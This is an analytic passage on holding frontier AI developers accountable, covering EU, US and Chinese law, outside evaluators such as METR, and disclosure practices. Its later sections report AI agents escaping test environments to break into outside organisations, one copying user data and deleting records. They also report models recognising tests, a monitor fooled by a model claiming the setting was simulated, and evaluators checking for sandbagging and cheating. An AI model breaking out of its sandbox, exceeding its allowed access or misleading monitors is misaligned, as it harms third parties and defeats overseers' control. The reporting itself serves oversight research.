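There is only weak evidence that stronger measures would have come without consultation, as the charge that consultation replaces accountability implies. The EU passed its Digital Services Act in 2022, when the Oversight Board was already working, so the Board evidently did not persuade European legislators to leave the matter to Meta. The Rohingya's case in the American courts failed because of Section 230, which is more than twenty years older than the Board. Consultation may well have given some politicians an excuse for doing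 nothing, but nobody has shown that it changed what they did.

The same European law provides for independent bodies that hear disputes between users and platforms, and one of them, the Appeals Centre Europe, can be compared with the Board. Meta cannot close the Centre, but platforms need not follow its decisions and often do not cooperate with it. The German article *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren* reports that platforms failed to hand over the disputed content in more than 7,000 of over 10,000 decisions. The user then wins automatically, but this means little because the platform can ignore the decision. Meta supplied the necessary material in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 admissible complaints about blocked Facebook and Instagram accounts.

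European users therefore have one body whose decisions Meta must follow, though Meta can stop funding it. They also have the Centre, which Meta cannot stop but does not have to obey. A legislature could combine the advantages of both by making the decisions of a body like the Centre binding and fining any platform that withheld evidence. Griffin goes further and argues for democratic control over markets, including legal limits on advertising based on tracking people, action against market concentration, and online services run for the public rather than for profit. All of this would need a government with power over the companies, and most of their users live in countries whose governments have very little such power.

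## The laws and pressures that reach frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers in the United States and China face their heaviest fines under European law. The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the Union, wherever it is based. California and New York have narrower laws, and China regulates AI services offered to its own public. The US Congress has not passed a general law on the safety of frontier models.

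| Rules | Who can demand information | Who judges, and the highest penalty | Position in early December 2026 | Who outside government can start a case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission, through its AI Office | The Commission, subject to the EU's highest court; 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Commission has sent information requests but fined nobody | Businesses that build products on a model |
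| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports | Courts, if the attorney general sues; $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 | Nobody, though anyone can report an incident |
| New York's RAISE Act | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Courts, if the attorney general sues; $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Nobody |
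| US federal law | No agency has a general power to do so | No general penalty | Senators have introduced a bill | Nobody |
| China's 2023 measures on generative AI | Cyberspace Administration and other ministries | The same authorities; suspension of the service, and penalties under other laws | In use, with hundreds of registered services | Users can complain |

### What the EU can demand

The AI Act's duties for models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a developer must keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on its model, and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Developers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and guard against theft. A model normally falls into this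 group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market before August 2025.

The European Commission's procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), allow it to demand a model's weights and as much access as the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging so that the developer cannot see what the inspectors are testing. When the Commission hires outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI companies in the previous year.

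If a test raises serious concern, Article 93 lets the Commission ask the developer to reduce the risk, restrict sales of the model, or withdraw or recall it. These are formally requests, but Article 101 lets the Commission fine a company that ignores one. A developer with a yearly turnover of €40 billion could face a fine of €1.2 billion. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the European market before opening formal proceedings if it has initial evidence of a breach.

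On paper, these powers include every part of accountability as Keohane defines it, but Europe has trouble providing enough staff to use them. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that the AI Office has around 125 staff, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times finding that only about 40 work in its AI safety unit. In November a group of campaigners and researchers urged European leaders to give the office the means to check what companies declare, such as their test results and the amount of computing they use.

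The EU also amended the Act just before enforcement began, through the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment and credit scoring, to December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices to August 2028. The Omnibus did not postpone the Commission's power to fine model developers. But if country B belonged to the EU and its regulators treated the medicine assistant as a medical device, the duties for such products would not apply for more than another year and a half.

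### The first inquiries

In late August 2026 the European Commission sent its first information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Some covered safety, security and outside testing. Others went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*).

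The harder cases concern accidents during testing. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that a Claude model had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed.

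The Commission received replies from OpenAI and Anthropic on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. Officially, the Commission had only sent requests and was studying the answers.

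The EU's AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the law, argue that this leaves Europeans unprotected while companies develop their models. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replies that the law applies from the testing phase if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's market.

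The Commission has a reasonable argument, at least against a company that already sells advanced models in Europe. Its guidance requires such a company to assess the risks of developing a model as well as those of selling or using it. On that reading, a careless test is a failure of risk assessment, whether or not the exemption covers the test itself. The argument is weaker if the model that escaped was a research version the company never offered to anyone. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point, once a case reaches it.

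### Who can set the European law in motion

Ordinary users cannot formally accuse a developer of breaking the duties for models. RGPD's *Article 89* gives that right to "downstream providers", businesses that build their own AI systems on another company's model. If a complaint leads to proceedings, the Commission must hear the business before closing them. The AI Office's public complaint tool covers certain finished AI products but not the duties on models, as PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* explains.

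The Act gives individuals more recourse over products. Under Recital 170, anyone with grounds to think that somebody has broken the law may complain to the market surveillance authority. A woman can complain about an app that breaks the new ban on sexual images, but she has to rely on the Commission to act if a developer hides the results of a dangerous test.

Complaining is also awkward for the businesses allowed to do it. They must give their names, and the developer they accuse can later see the file. A small company would be reporting a supplier whose model runs its main product. Developers' employees can report anonymously, so the AI Office may learn more from them than from customers.

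In the medicine assistant case, the only party with a plausible right to complain would be the local firm that built the app, which the company blames for the mistake. Article 89 does not require the firm to be based in the EU, but the complaint channel covers only models on the EU market. The Commission also judges large-scale risks "at Union level", so sick children in B would matter mainly as evidence of what might happen to children in Europe. A fine would not compensate their parents. The EU shelved planned liability rules that would have made it easier to hold AI companies responsible for harm, and Benifei and his colleagues want to fill that gap.

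### California, New York and Washington

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Large developers have published such plans, so the law already has some effect. Its maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for companies of this size, and a public lawsuit by the attorney general would probably hurt them more than the fine.

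The definition of catastrophic risk covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in damage, wherever the victims live. It applies only if the model helped someone make a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. Harm to several hundred children in B who took the wrong dose of a fever medicine would fall outside the definition, because the assistant did none of these things.

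New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's SB 53 but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Neither state lets an injured person sue under these rules, although SB 53 protects employees who report dangers and lets them sue if their employer retaliates.

The states' laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy of light regulation. In September 2026 Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed stricter regulation, with a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November, partly because of voters' worries about AI and data centres. They take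 control in January 2027, but overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of both houses.

Some Americans would rather not have a central regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that government license several private bodies to certify developers that choose to join. Those developers would gain protection from tort suits over what customers do with their models. Ball thinks governments adapt too slowly, and he wants oversight to cover whole companies, including their internal use of AI, rather than single models. Such oversight would suit the summer's accidents better than rules that apply only once a company sells a model.

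His scheme does much less for people harmed by misuse. The voice-cloning victims would lose the chance to sue the developer and would have to trust a certifier the developer had chosen. Ball includes safeguards against certifiers competing to be lenient, and better oversight could in principle mean fewer victims. But the people who would give up a legal right, many of them abroad, have no part in making the bargain.

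### China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, give officials more direct control than any Western law. Before offering a service that could influence public opinion, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Officials can inspect the company and require it to explain where its training data came from, and users can complain to them. The rules enforce government control over speech as well as safety, since companies must keep out content that threatens state power or national unity.

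The measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company that develops a model without offering it to people there is exempt. The rules do not protect a hospital in Kenya or Brazil that runs a Chinese model from downloaded weights, although Chinese companies are the leading suppliers of such models. Chinese officials can put heavy pressure on a developer over harm abroad if they wish, but foreigners have no right to ask them to.

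### International bodies

No international body can fine a frontier developer or order it to change a model. Three of them can spread information or shape what governments do:

- **The United Nations** created a scientific panel of 40 independent experts in 2025, along with a yearly Global Dialogue between governments and others. The panel summarises research without telling governments what to do.
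- **The network of government AI institutes**, which includes those of the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya, compares methods for testing models. It has no power over companies that refuse to cooperate.
- **The Council of Europe's convention on AI**, open for signature since 2024, binds the governments that ratify it. It covers public bodies' use of AI, but each government may decide how to deal with private companies. A conference of member governments reviews progress.

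*The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) cites a Council of Europe inventory showing that, between 2015 and 2021, international organisations launched 166 AI initiatives and national authorities launched 154. The paper calls this a regime complex, meaning a set of overlapping arrangements with no central institution. A developer can choose which guidelines to quote, and someone with a complaint may not find any institution obliged to answer it.

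Two newer proposals would go further. Finland and Norway have led 20 other countries in calling for an international body to monitor AI safety, and Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board. Trump has dismissed the existential risks of AI as a "hoax", and the US government opposes international regulation. Monitoring without sanctions would still be useful if governments that can impose penalties used the findings. But an international body could do little about a model that the United States refused to let it examine.

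### Investors, customers, staff and neighbours

Anthropic came under a new kind of outside pressure on 19 November 2026, when it sold about $81 billion of shares to the public. A listed company must publish its finances and main risks, and shareholders can sue if it misleads them. They could have grounds to sue over a hidden safety problem that lowered the share price, but not over one that harmed only people who own no shares.

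Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects alongside shareholders' returns. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and in a listed company they must hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A pension fund or a wealthy charity could buy enough shares to sue, but the parents in B could not.

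Business customers can do more through their contracts, but they lose bargaining power as they build more of their work around one model. A large hospital group will also ask mainly about its own patients.

Employees know more than any customer and have skills that are hard to replace. But *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes Hamish Hobbs, a policy researcher in Britain, who thinks that even staff at AI companies "feel powerless to control the pace of change". OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October, in a dispute over handling sensitive information, may make others more cautious about speaking out. Staff who own shares also have money to lose if their company slows down.

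Of the five groups around an AI developer, only the people who live near its data centres have a binding say. They can vote to stop a project, which a petition or an advisory panel cannot do. In November, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures to restrict the building of data centres, by CNBC's count, and opponents of the centres won nearly all of them.

Their power covers land, electricity and water, but not what the company trains inside the building. A developer can move to another town or country, where people may have weaker protection. Several defeats could still raise the cost of training a model, and have already shown politicians that AI can lose them votes.

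### The pauses of 2026

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the idea. OpenAI and Anthropic have since held back some of their own work.

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also suspended general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

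These decisions had real costs, and public pressure may well have contributed to them. Nine days before OpenAI's September pause, Regnier warned that the Commission could restrict or recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The timing proves little, however, because OpenAI had just had an accident that would be enough to explain the pause.

The pauses are self-restraint because the companies kept every decision about them. OpenAI decided when its systems were safe enough to restart, and Anthropic will decide whether its security has improved. Nobody outside had a right to hear the evidence first, and the only penalty for resuming a week early would have been criticism. A company that paused can reverse its decision if rivals speed up and investors object.

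Investors have not objected so far. Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price within a week of the listing, but Fortune reported that by 4 December, four days after Amodei's announcement, they were about 45 per cent above that price. The six-week delay is also short, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

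European law can turn such a promise into an obligation. During talks with the Commission, a developer can offer commitments to reduce a large-scale risk, and the Commission can make them binding. If the company then breaks them, the Commission can reopen the case. Someone outside the company would therefore judge whether it had kept a promise to pause. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, has proposed talks with the main developers about the pace of AI. Having a public authority involved would also be useful because, as Ball points out, rival companies risk breaking competition law if they share safety information directly. An agreement among them to slow down could raise the same problem.

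### Whether strong law at home is enough

Someone might accept these gaps and still argue for a strong American law. American courts can summon the managers, seize the company's money and order changes that no court in B could enforce. A developer usually serves every country from the same few models, so a danger that California makes it remove is removed for everyone. Rules against AI-assisted weapons or uncontrolled hacking would protect people in B as well as Californians, and legislators could pass them without waiting for an international agreement.

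This argument holds well for dangers that threaten everyone alike, but less well for harms that voters at home never see, as SB 53's definition of catastrophe shows. Legislators could widen the definition, but parents in California have little reason to push for tests in B's language.

A home government may also use its control over a company for its own purposes. In 2026 US export control orders delayed the EU's access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and European officials needed months to test it. An EU official admitted that this could happen again. The United States may have had sound security reasons, but a smaller country would have less chance of getting a model to test than the EU, a rich ally with its own AI law. Strong home law would therefore help people abroad only if it also gave them, or their regulators, a right to information and a hearing.

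Rules made in Brussels or Sacramento already benefit some people elsewhere. Anyone in the world can read the training summaries that European law requires and use them to find out whether a developer has used their work. If European inspectors find that a model will help to make a weapon, the developer will probably retrain the model that everyone uses.

The benefit depends on which part of the system the company repairs. Retraining changes the model's weights, so the repair applies wherever that model is used, while a filter or an age check can differ from one country to the next, as X's restrictions on Grok did. If the Commission ordered a recall, the developer would have to withdraw the model from the EU but could still sell it in B. A European test of a medical assistant would probably use European languages, so it could miss the error that made the children ill.

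Even if people in B were well protected, it would still be unclear why officials in Brussels should decide for them. Tallberg and colleagues distinguish how AI rules are made from the outcomes they produce, and want to judge both by standards such as democracy and justice. Eva Erman and Markus Furendal, two political theorists in that group, use this distinction in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance*. They object that people often call AI governance good if it merely avoids bad results. They argue that global AI governance also needs at least a minimum of democracy to be legitimate, and that much of what exists does not meet this standard.

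By their standard, people can object to foreign protection as well as foreign neglect. Nobody in B voted for the Commission's rules or can remove the officials who apply them. The complaint is strongest where the rules settle a question on which countries disagree, and weaker where they only keep a dangerous product off the market, since people in B can still make stricter rules.

A right to be heard would partly meet it. The EU could let foreign regulators file complaints about models under Article 89, as businesses already can, and require the Commission to answer them before closing a case. The parents could then take the doctors' records to their own health ministry, which could send them to an authority that can inspect the model and fine its maker.

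## The evidence used to judge frontier AI developers

A regulator that can fine a developer still has to find out what the developer did. Keohane would count information as useful only if it were affordable, interpreted and in the hands of accountability holders with a motive to use it. The parents in B have the motive but almost none of the information, which is held by company engineers who have little reason to use it against their employer.

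Keohane's 2007 lecture also argues for openness unless there is a good reason for secrecy. He thinks further public debate can repair the harm openness sometimes does, but the public can do nothing about decisions that unaccountable officials make in secret. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane 2006) argues that a global institution is legitimate only if outside people and organisations can help to question and revise its goals. The article concerns global bodies such as the World Trade Organization, while the lecture applies its standards to places where the state is weak. The argument for openness applies to AI developers because their staff, too, know far more than outsiders. It allows a developer to keep a secret for a good reason, and many of the disputes of 2026 were about whether the developer had one.

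### One claim, from test to public

Outsiders could trace one safety claim from 2026 most of the way from the original test to newspaper coverage. The claim was about how much Anthropic's AI models speed up the building of their successors. A large speedup could cause dangerous abilities to appear suddenly. Anthropic discussed this danger in a Risk Report in February, relying partly on a survey about the use of its models.

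In May, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticized the survey's sample size and wording, and its own earlier research had found that people rarely answer such surveys accurately.

Anthropic published another Risk Report in August, and this time it gave METR a private version and other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

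METR published a longer study on the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its staff had worked on the study with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They thought AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

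| Step | Who took it | How it depended on Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the threshold | Anthropic, in its own safety policy | The company wrote the standard for judging itself |
| Choosing the main measure | Anthropic, which adapted an outside index of test scores | The company decided what its version would include |
| Running the tests | Anthropic, on models it had not released | Nobody else had these models |
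| Seeing the raw results | Anthropic's staff and METR's team | METR saw what the company agreed to share |
| Writing the reports | Anthropic wrote the Risk Report, METR the reviews | Anthropic could remove non-public information from the reviews |
| Explaining them to the public | METR, journalists, commentators and an Anthropic co-founder | Journalists and commentators had only the edited text |

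Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR disclosed this and warned that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts made the work harder to check, but argued that explaining what drove the speed-up would give others a roadmap for going faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). His argument is reasonable, because publishing that explanation would increase the danger that METR was studying. But the cuts also protect Anthropic's lead over its rivals, and readers of the public version cannot tell which purpose each cut served.

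The study did not settle whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who read the study and the company's policy and thought the company had crossed the threshold. McCandlish promised a further report on where the company stood against its policy, so Anthropic would be reporting on a threshold it had set itself.

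### System cards and safety frameworks

Most models get much less outside scrutiny than this. The main public evidence about them is the system card, in which the developer reports a model's tested abilities, risks and safeguards. The developer chooses what to test and what to publish. Ball points out that developers adjust their models' weights almost every week, so the card also goes out of date quickly.

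Some AI developers publish safety frameworks, in which they name the abilities that would make a model dangerous and promise safeguards for when a model reaches them. In February 2025 METR's *Updates* listed eight companies that had published one, none of them Chinese: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and G42, which is based in the United Arab Emirates.

Keohane says in his lecture that an institution's legitimacy is in doubt if its conduct differs egregiously from its own stated procedures, which is a reason to take these promises seriously. A framework lets outsiders look for such a difference, but only if they can learn whether a model has reached the danger point. In Anthropic's case, even reviewers with access to internal data could say only that it was plausible that the model had reached that point.

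Evidence from other industries gives some reason for caution about relying on what companies disclose. Gorwa and Garton Ash (2020), in *Democratic Transparency in the Platform Society*, cite a survey of American disclosure schemes for chemical spills, which suggested that companies may have reported as little as a quarter of what they should have. They conclude that transparency cannot replace regulation and often needs a regulator behind it. OpenAI partly agrees, saying in *Research acceleration* (2026) that the law should require AI developers to track and report signs that AI is speeding up its own development.

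### Why abilities are getting harder to measure

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

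Each increase makes the next measurement more expensive, because people must be paid to do the tasks. Timing two experts on each of 50 tasks that last 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of skilled work. At the current rate, a set of tasks twice as long as those the best models can manage would be out of date in less than four months.

Most of the tasks also have answers that a computer can check, which suits programming better than work that needs judgement. METR tried some tasks without such answers. Models designed new evaluations, none of which METR's researchers found useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments (Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026)).

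OpenAI's figures for its own research are quite different. It estimated that in October its agents succeeded at 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such data that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in real work. Both sets of figures may be accurate, because everyday research is messier than a task with a checkable answer, but a regulator who saw only one set would misjudge the technology. Naam also notes that Anthropic has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's, so outsiders cannot compare the two companies in this way.

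Newspapers and executives have often read METR's chart as a forecast. *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), published in Malaysia by *The Star*, describes optimists who take it as proof that human-level AI is near, pessimists who take it as proof that disaster is coming, and chief executives who have changed strategy because AI might replace whole departments. The chart does not measure job losses or the chance of disaster.

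### Scorecards

Two outside scorecards summarize this material for non-specialists. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 for how much they disclose about their models. In the December 2025 edition, the average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, computing power and how people use their models after release.

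The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, publishes the AI Safety Index, for which independent experts grade companies on 35 indicators in six areas. In December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies (xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba) each received a D or D minus.

A journalist in B can report a letter grade without understanding the tests behind it, so the scorecards provide some of the interpretation that Keohane asks for. They are less useful as evidence of safety. IBM's high score reflects how much it publishes, and a company could also score well by disclosing everything about a dangerous model. The Safety Index assesses safety more directly, but its expert reviewers rely heavily on what companies publish or choose to tell them. A secretive company with good practices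 would therefore get a poor grade, though this gives it a reason to be more open.

### Who found out about the intrusions

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July 2026, which prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began on 23 July, went through 141,006 test runs, and by the next day had found the break-ins by Claude models at three organisations. The instructions had told the models that they had no internet access, but a setup error had left the environment connected.

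Anthropic wrote to the three organisations on 27 July and disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By then it had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic published quickly, a week after its first search, but the earliest incident dated from April, and the company might not have looked for it in July if a rival had kept quiet.

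The first search had also missed a case, which Anthropic found in August while collecting records for METR. An early version of another model had entered outside systems in January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, using a Claude model to review the 9.2 million that an automated scan had picked out. The search found all four known cases and nothing else as serious, but using one Claude model to check others carries a risk. When Anthropic tested one type of monitor on the worst case, the monitor missed it because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the setting was simulated.

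Anthropic's explanation changed too. In July it described the cases as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models. By September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. It admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed from what the model wrote.

Other developers had similar cases. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had entered another company's systems during testing, and in September the Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had entered three. Britain's AI Security Institute, rather than the developer, discovered another case. It reported on 4 August that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's own tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

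People in other countries could check very little of this. Anthropic's July account did not name the organisations or their countries. Anthropic withheld most of the records to protect the organisations, which is a fair reason, and later published the record of the case that worried it most. In another case, the model had copied user data in bulk and deleted records. That organisation's customers could not find out whether their data had been copied unless the organisation told them. Even the European Commission had to ask the companies whether any of the incidents had affected the EU.

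Outside investigators also depended on the companies for evidence. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI examining the Hugging Face case, but spent six days there over three visits. They received a more complete set of records only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

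### When a model recognises a test

Anthropic had audited its models before release, but nothing in the audits suggested behaviour this serious. One possible reason such audits mislead is that models can often recognise when they are being tested. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked leading models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. METR has raised the same concern about Anthropic's assessments of its Claude Opus models.

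A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. The intrusions suggest that believing it is in a test can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic rebuilt one of the scenarios as a simulation, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time, but only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated. The newer models may be safer, but the test cannot show what they would do if they mistook a real system for a simulation. In two of the three cases that Anthropic studied closely, the model had said that the real systems were simulated. In the third, it recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack.

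Evaluators have some ways around the problem. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning for signs that it was underperforming on purpose. The review suggested that the model probably was not, but found many cases of cheating. METR's confidence also rested on OpenAI's answers to METR's "assurance checklist" (METR, *Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). A later review of Anthropic relied partly on the company's replies to more than two dozen questions. In 2025 METR said that it had to assume Anthropic was answering in good faith, and that its own methods would not hold up against a developer that tried to game them.

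### Three dismissals at OpenAI

If evaluators have to rely on a company's answers, it matters which employees are free to give them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". In an Associated Press report that covered both sides, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

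The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, since a job that involves talking to evaluators can still come with rules about what to tell them. Outsiders can't judge without seeing what the researchers sent and what the rules said. METR's own rules also restrict who can know about this contact. They sort information into six levels of confidentiality, and at the strictest level only the researchers involved may know which developer they are working with.

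Whatever happened, the next researcher who notices a gap in the data will have to consider whether she could lose her job for pointing it out to METR. Existing law may not reassure her. California's SB 53 protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with the authority to deal with the danger, but it does not mention private evaluators.

### Audits, guaranteed access and protection for staff

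In September Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to what its employees have, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside some banks. Later that month leading AI executives and President Trump signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but it does not specify how the reviews should work.

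Anthropic began to act on its promise in October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant, so evaluators would see the evidence and share their conclusions. Six METR employees now have company computers, office space and access to internal systems, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels of access. Evaluators need the company's approval to publish only at the lowest level. At the other two, they can publicly dispute any cuts the company requires.

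These terms resulted from a dispute. Reuters' sources said that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major cuts. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

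Critics doubt that an evaluator working at a developer's invitation can act as an inspector. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have close social ties with employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges compares this with the much stricter rules for accountants, who would have to withdraw from an audit if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing.

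METR's conduct supports part of this criticism. It has publicly contradicted Anthropic more than once, so its judgement seems independent, but its access depends on developers. METR and Redwood stood by their findings about OpenAI and said that the company's cuts had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced some of their writing and editing decisions. An inspector with a legal right to enter would not have had to consider that risk.

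The companies' main objection concerns trade secrets. According to Reuters, they fear that evaluators could take what they learn to a rival. One proposal is to have company staff watch evaluators as they work, which would undermine the private interviews with employees that METR has asked for. Another is to bar evaluators placed at one developer from working at another at the same time, which would make it harder to compare companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows a less restrictive arrangement. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and METR wrote a private report for each. The companies decided which confidential evidence METR could publish but had no control over the rest of the text.

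Security is a more serious objection to outside testing. The four intrusions that Anthropic disclosed all happened in test environments built by one outside partner. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company lifted a pause on outside security tests at the end of August and introduced new rules for testers. METR had two security incidents of its own in 2026, though it believes nobody reached sensitive information. An evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is an obvious target for spies. But outsiders can also improve security. A METR employee who spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems found several new weaknesses, and a similar exercise at OpenAI also found some.

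Cost is a weaker objection, at least for the largest companies. METR takes no payment, although developers give it free use of their models. By August it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, less than 0.1% of what Anthropic's share sale brought in. Skilled evaluators are harder to find than money. A law could charge developers a fee for evaluations and let a regulator choose the evaluators. Smaller developers would need a lower fee or an exemption.

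Secrecy is also a stronger reason not to publish evidence than not to show it to an authority. A few officials could read the full METR study under a duty of confidentiality without McCandlish's roadmap reaching rivals. A law could likewise add evaluators approved by a regulator to the list of people to whom employees may safely disclose information. This would answer the objection that protecting employees would let them give secrets to anyone.

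### Readers elsewhere

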